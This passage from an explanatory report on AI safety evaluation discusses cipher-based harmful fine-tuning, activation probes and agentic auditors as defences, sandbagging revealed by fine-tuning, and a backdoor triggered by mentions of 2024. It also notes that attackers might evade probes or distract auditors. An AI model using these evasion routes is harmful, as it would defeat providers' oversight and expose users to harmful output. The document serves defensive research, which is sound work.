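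Customers can also weaken a model's safety without meaning to. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes how fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour even when the training data contain nothing harmful, and suggests that most well-meaning developers don't know this. A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore needs to check the resulting models, even if it trusts its customers.

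### Reading the model's internal activity

One defence is to monitor the model's internal activity instead of its inputs and outputs. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built a benchmark called CIFR to compare such defences. It contains copies of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned for harmless purposes, such as general conversation and questions about proteins, and seven copies fine-tuned to answer harmful requests in different ciphers. They chose a large model partly because they had found the gap between plain-text and cipher performance shrinks as models grow, which fits the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

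Their main defence is a probe, a very small program that reads the model's activity at layer 32. At that layer, the model represents the last token of a request as a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the request is harmful. The provider can then block requests above a chosen probability or send them for review. The probe adds little computation because the model produces the numbers anyway.

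Youstra and colleagues trained a single probe on activity from several fine-tuned copies of the model, including four of the seven that were taught ciphers. They tested it on new requests and on the three ciphers left out of its training. The table shows the share of harmful enciphered requests that each defence caught.

| Cipher | In the probe's training? | Probe | Separate AI monitor | Fine-tuned model checking itself | Standard content filter |
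|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random alphabets | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99.7–99.8% | 0% |
| A third random alphabet | No | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Number code | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Letters placed in a keyed grid | No | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Code disguised as ordinary text | Yes | 100% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 0% |
| Another disguised code | No | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 0.2% |

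The figure of over 99% holds for six of the seven ciphers. The exception is the random alphabet that the probe hadn't seen, which is the closest test here to a newly invented cipher. The probe missed about 32 of every 1,000 harmful requests in that alphabet, and both AI monitors did better. The probe outperformed the monitors on the disguised codes, where they often missed harmful requests.

The scores don't show whether the probe detects harm in ciphertext or just detects ciphertext. Youstra and colleagues tested the cipher-trained copies only on harmful requests and did not define harmless uses of them, so a defence that flagged everything in a cipher would have scored 100%. They also told both AI monitors to watch for encrypted messages, so the monitors' high scores don't show whether they detected harm either. On the copies with harmless training, the probe did distinguish harmful from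 harmless English requests almost perfectly.

The difference may not matter to a provider that bans private codes, but it would matter a great deal to a hospital that enciphers its records for privacy, because the provider might block all its requests. Adding harmless enciphered requests to the benchmark would settle the question.

A probe trained only on English requests detected harmful requests in ciphers poorly, and adding a single family of ciphers to its training improved it greatly. We might expect the English-only probe to do better if the model turned ciphertext into its usual internal version of English. Fang and Marks found English in the later layers of a model writing ROT-13, so the probe's layer, 32 of 80, may be too early. The added ciphers may also have taught the probe to look for signs of encoding.

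The most important gap is that the study didn't test an attacker who knew about the probe. People who fine-tune a model choose the data that shape its internal activity, so they might be able to change what the probe reads. The 99% detection rate applies to attackers who aren't trying to avoid the probe.

Hiding from every probe may be hard. Youstra and colleagues found a pattern of activity that identified harmful requests, removed it, and looked for another. They could repeat this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy. A provider could use several probes that rely on different patterns. But each would add false alarms, and an attacker might still find training data that affects them all.

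### Sending in an auditor

A probe catches requests as they arrive, whereas Egler and colleagues tried to identify harmful fine-tuning before the provider deploys the model. Their auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent, meaning that it took a series of actions with tools. For each case, it could access the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and had to give a risk score from 0 to 10.

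The auditor could read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or converted into a format it suspected the customer had taught the model. In one audit, it worked out a random alphabet from three training examples and sent the same enciphered question to both models. The original gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the cipher. GPT-4 had failed to learn such an alphabet from 25 examples in its prompt, although this auditor also had code tools.

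Egler and colleagues audited each of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of harmful-model audits that raised an alarm when they set the alarm threshold so that at most 0%, 1% or 5% of harmless-model audits raised one.

| Auditor's tools | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
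| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with summaries of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The evaluation in the first row is the closest to prompt-only, and it missed about four-fifths of the harmful cases at the 1% level. Reading the training data and adapting the questions to it raised detection considerably.

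The main result, 56.2% detection with 1% false alarms, is less reliable than it looks. Ninety of the 160 audits of harmful models raised an alarm, as did one of the 100 audits of harmless ones. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%, and the uncertainty is greater here because the 100 audits covered only five harmless models. Raising the threshold enough to remove that one false alarm would have cut detection to 6.2%. Detection rates at 5% false alarms vary much less from one set of tools to the next, so the roughly 60% detection at that level is probably a better guide.

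False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose customers submit 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 of them are harmful. An auditor with the published rates would catch about 56 of the harmful jobs and flag 999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. People would have to review every flagged job, or the provider would turn away many honest customers.

Some of the false alarms were reasonable. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little written material online, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. Egler and colleagues counted the model as harmless because of the purpose of its training, but a provider that cares about the model's behaviour might still want to know about these failures. Egler and colleagues also point out that a capable auditor can get a harmful answer from an ordinary model, which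 is one reason to query the original model as well.

A second auditor that reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score caught 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same two tools. This approach requires more than ten times as many audits. Detection was lowest for a model whose training data showed no visible sign of harm. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

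An auditor can check a model before release, and a probe can catch some of what the auditor missed. Neither helps with open-weight models, because someone running the model on their own computers can leave out both.

### Is fine-tuned testing worth it?

One objection to fine-tuning every model before release is that it's expensive. The gpt-oss study assumes an attacker with over a million dollars to spend on computing, and a developer simulating that attacker also needs experts who can collect suitable training data. Many smaller companies couldn't afford to do that for every release.

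A small test costs far less. In the sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues, training on one worked answer revealed abilities that weeks of prompting had missed. A developer could first train the model on a few good demonstrations and run a larger test only if the score comes close to a dangerous level. Even if the small test changes nothing, a larger one might still succeed, as it does for a model that learns a cipher slowly over thousands of examples. Developers of open-weight models have the strongest reason to run the larger test because they can't withdraw the weights later.

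Another objection is that fine-tuning can teach the ability it was meant to measure. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to misbehave whenever its prompt mentions 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this, so success would reveal very little about a newer model's hidden abilities. Treating every taught skill as a hidden one could needlessly delay useful releases.

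If attackers can fine-tune the model, it makes little difference whether training revealed the ability or created it, since they could get it either way. The risk then depends on how much data and computing the training took, and whether attackers have that much. If only the developer can fine-tune the model, it matters whether the model had the ability before training, because a skill that first appears after 20,000 examples isn't a risk from the model as released.

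Developers can reduce the confusion by training on different tasks from those in the test. But if a model underperforms only on the test tasks, training on others might not reveal it, as happened with Oak. Giving an older model the same demonstrations would show whether the skill is simply easy to teach.

While a model's weights are secure and customers can't train it, fine-tuned testing is usually relevant only as a check on deliberate underperformance. But weights can leak, and companies can offer fine-tuning later. Even without fine-tuning, newer models may learn from a long prompt what older ones learned only through training, as they seem to do with some ciphers. Prompted tests of a closed model should therefore include worked examples and reference material, since any user could supply them.

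The test also carries a risk, because an employee could misuse a model trained to be as dangerous as possible, or an outsider could steal it. That risk justifies tightening security around the trained copy and deleting it afterwards, but it is a weaker reason to skip the test when the developer is about to give everyone the weights needed to make such a model.

### What an evaluation should report

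A result such as "the model can't do this" is hard to use without knowing how the evaluators tried to get it to. Four pieces of information would make it much easier to judge:

- **Access assumed.** Who could prompt the model, who could fine-tune it and who could download it? The evaluators should say which safeguards were on and what would make them repeat the test, such as a new fine-tuning service.
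- **Elicitation tried.** This includes the prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts, and whether the evaluators used a version that refuses. If they trained the model, they should give the method, the number of passes and the computing used.
- **Data used.** How many different examples were there, where did they come from, and how closely did they resemble the test? A cipher study should also say whether the examples included translations or the key.
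- **Score at each stage.** The evaluators should report results before and after each change, with the number of questions and the variation between repeated runs.

Repeated runs matter because fine-tuning can make safety scores less stable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* examines how much a safety benchmark's results vary with chance and trivial changes in procedure.

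The invented scores below show why the stages need separate lines.

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Released model, prompted | 0% |
| Version without refusals, prompted | 31% |
| With tools and worked examples | 44% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 47% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 72% |

Readers who saw only the zero might think the model knew nothing about the subject, while those who saw only the 72% might think any user could reach that score. The full table shows that refusals hid much of the model's ability, that a little fine-tuning added almost nothing to a good prompt, and that someone with 10,000 suitable examples could get a much higher score.

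The equivalent table for GPT-4 and the random alphabet would have no row for GPT-4 without fine-tuning, given the full key in its prompt and room to write out each letter.

Evaluators can't always publish everything. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their training to avoid helping attackers, and OpenAI allows itself to shorten or redact its published results for safety or commercial secrecy. Dangerous training data should stay private, but evaluators can usually give its size, its general source and the score at each stage without releasing the examples.
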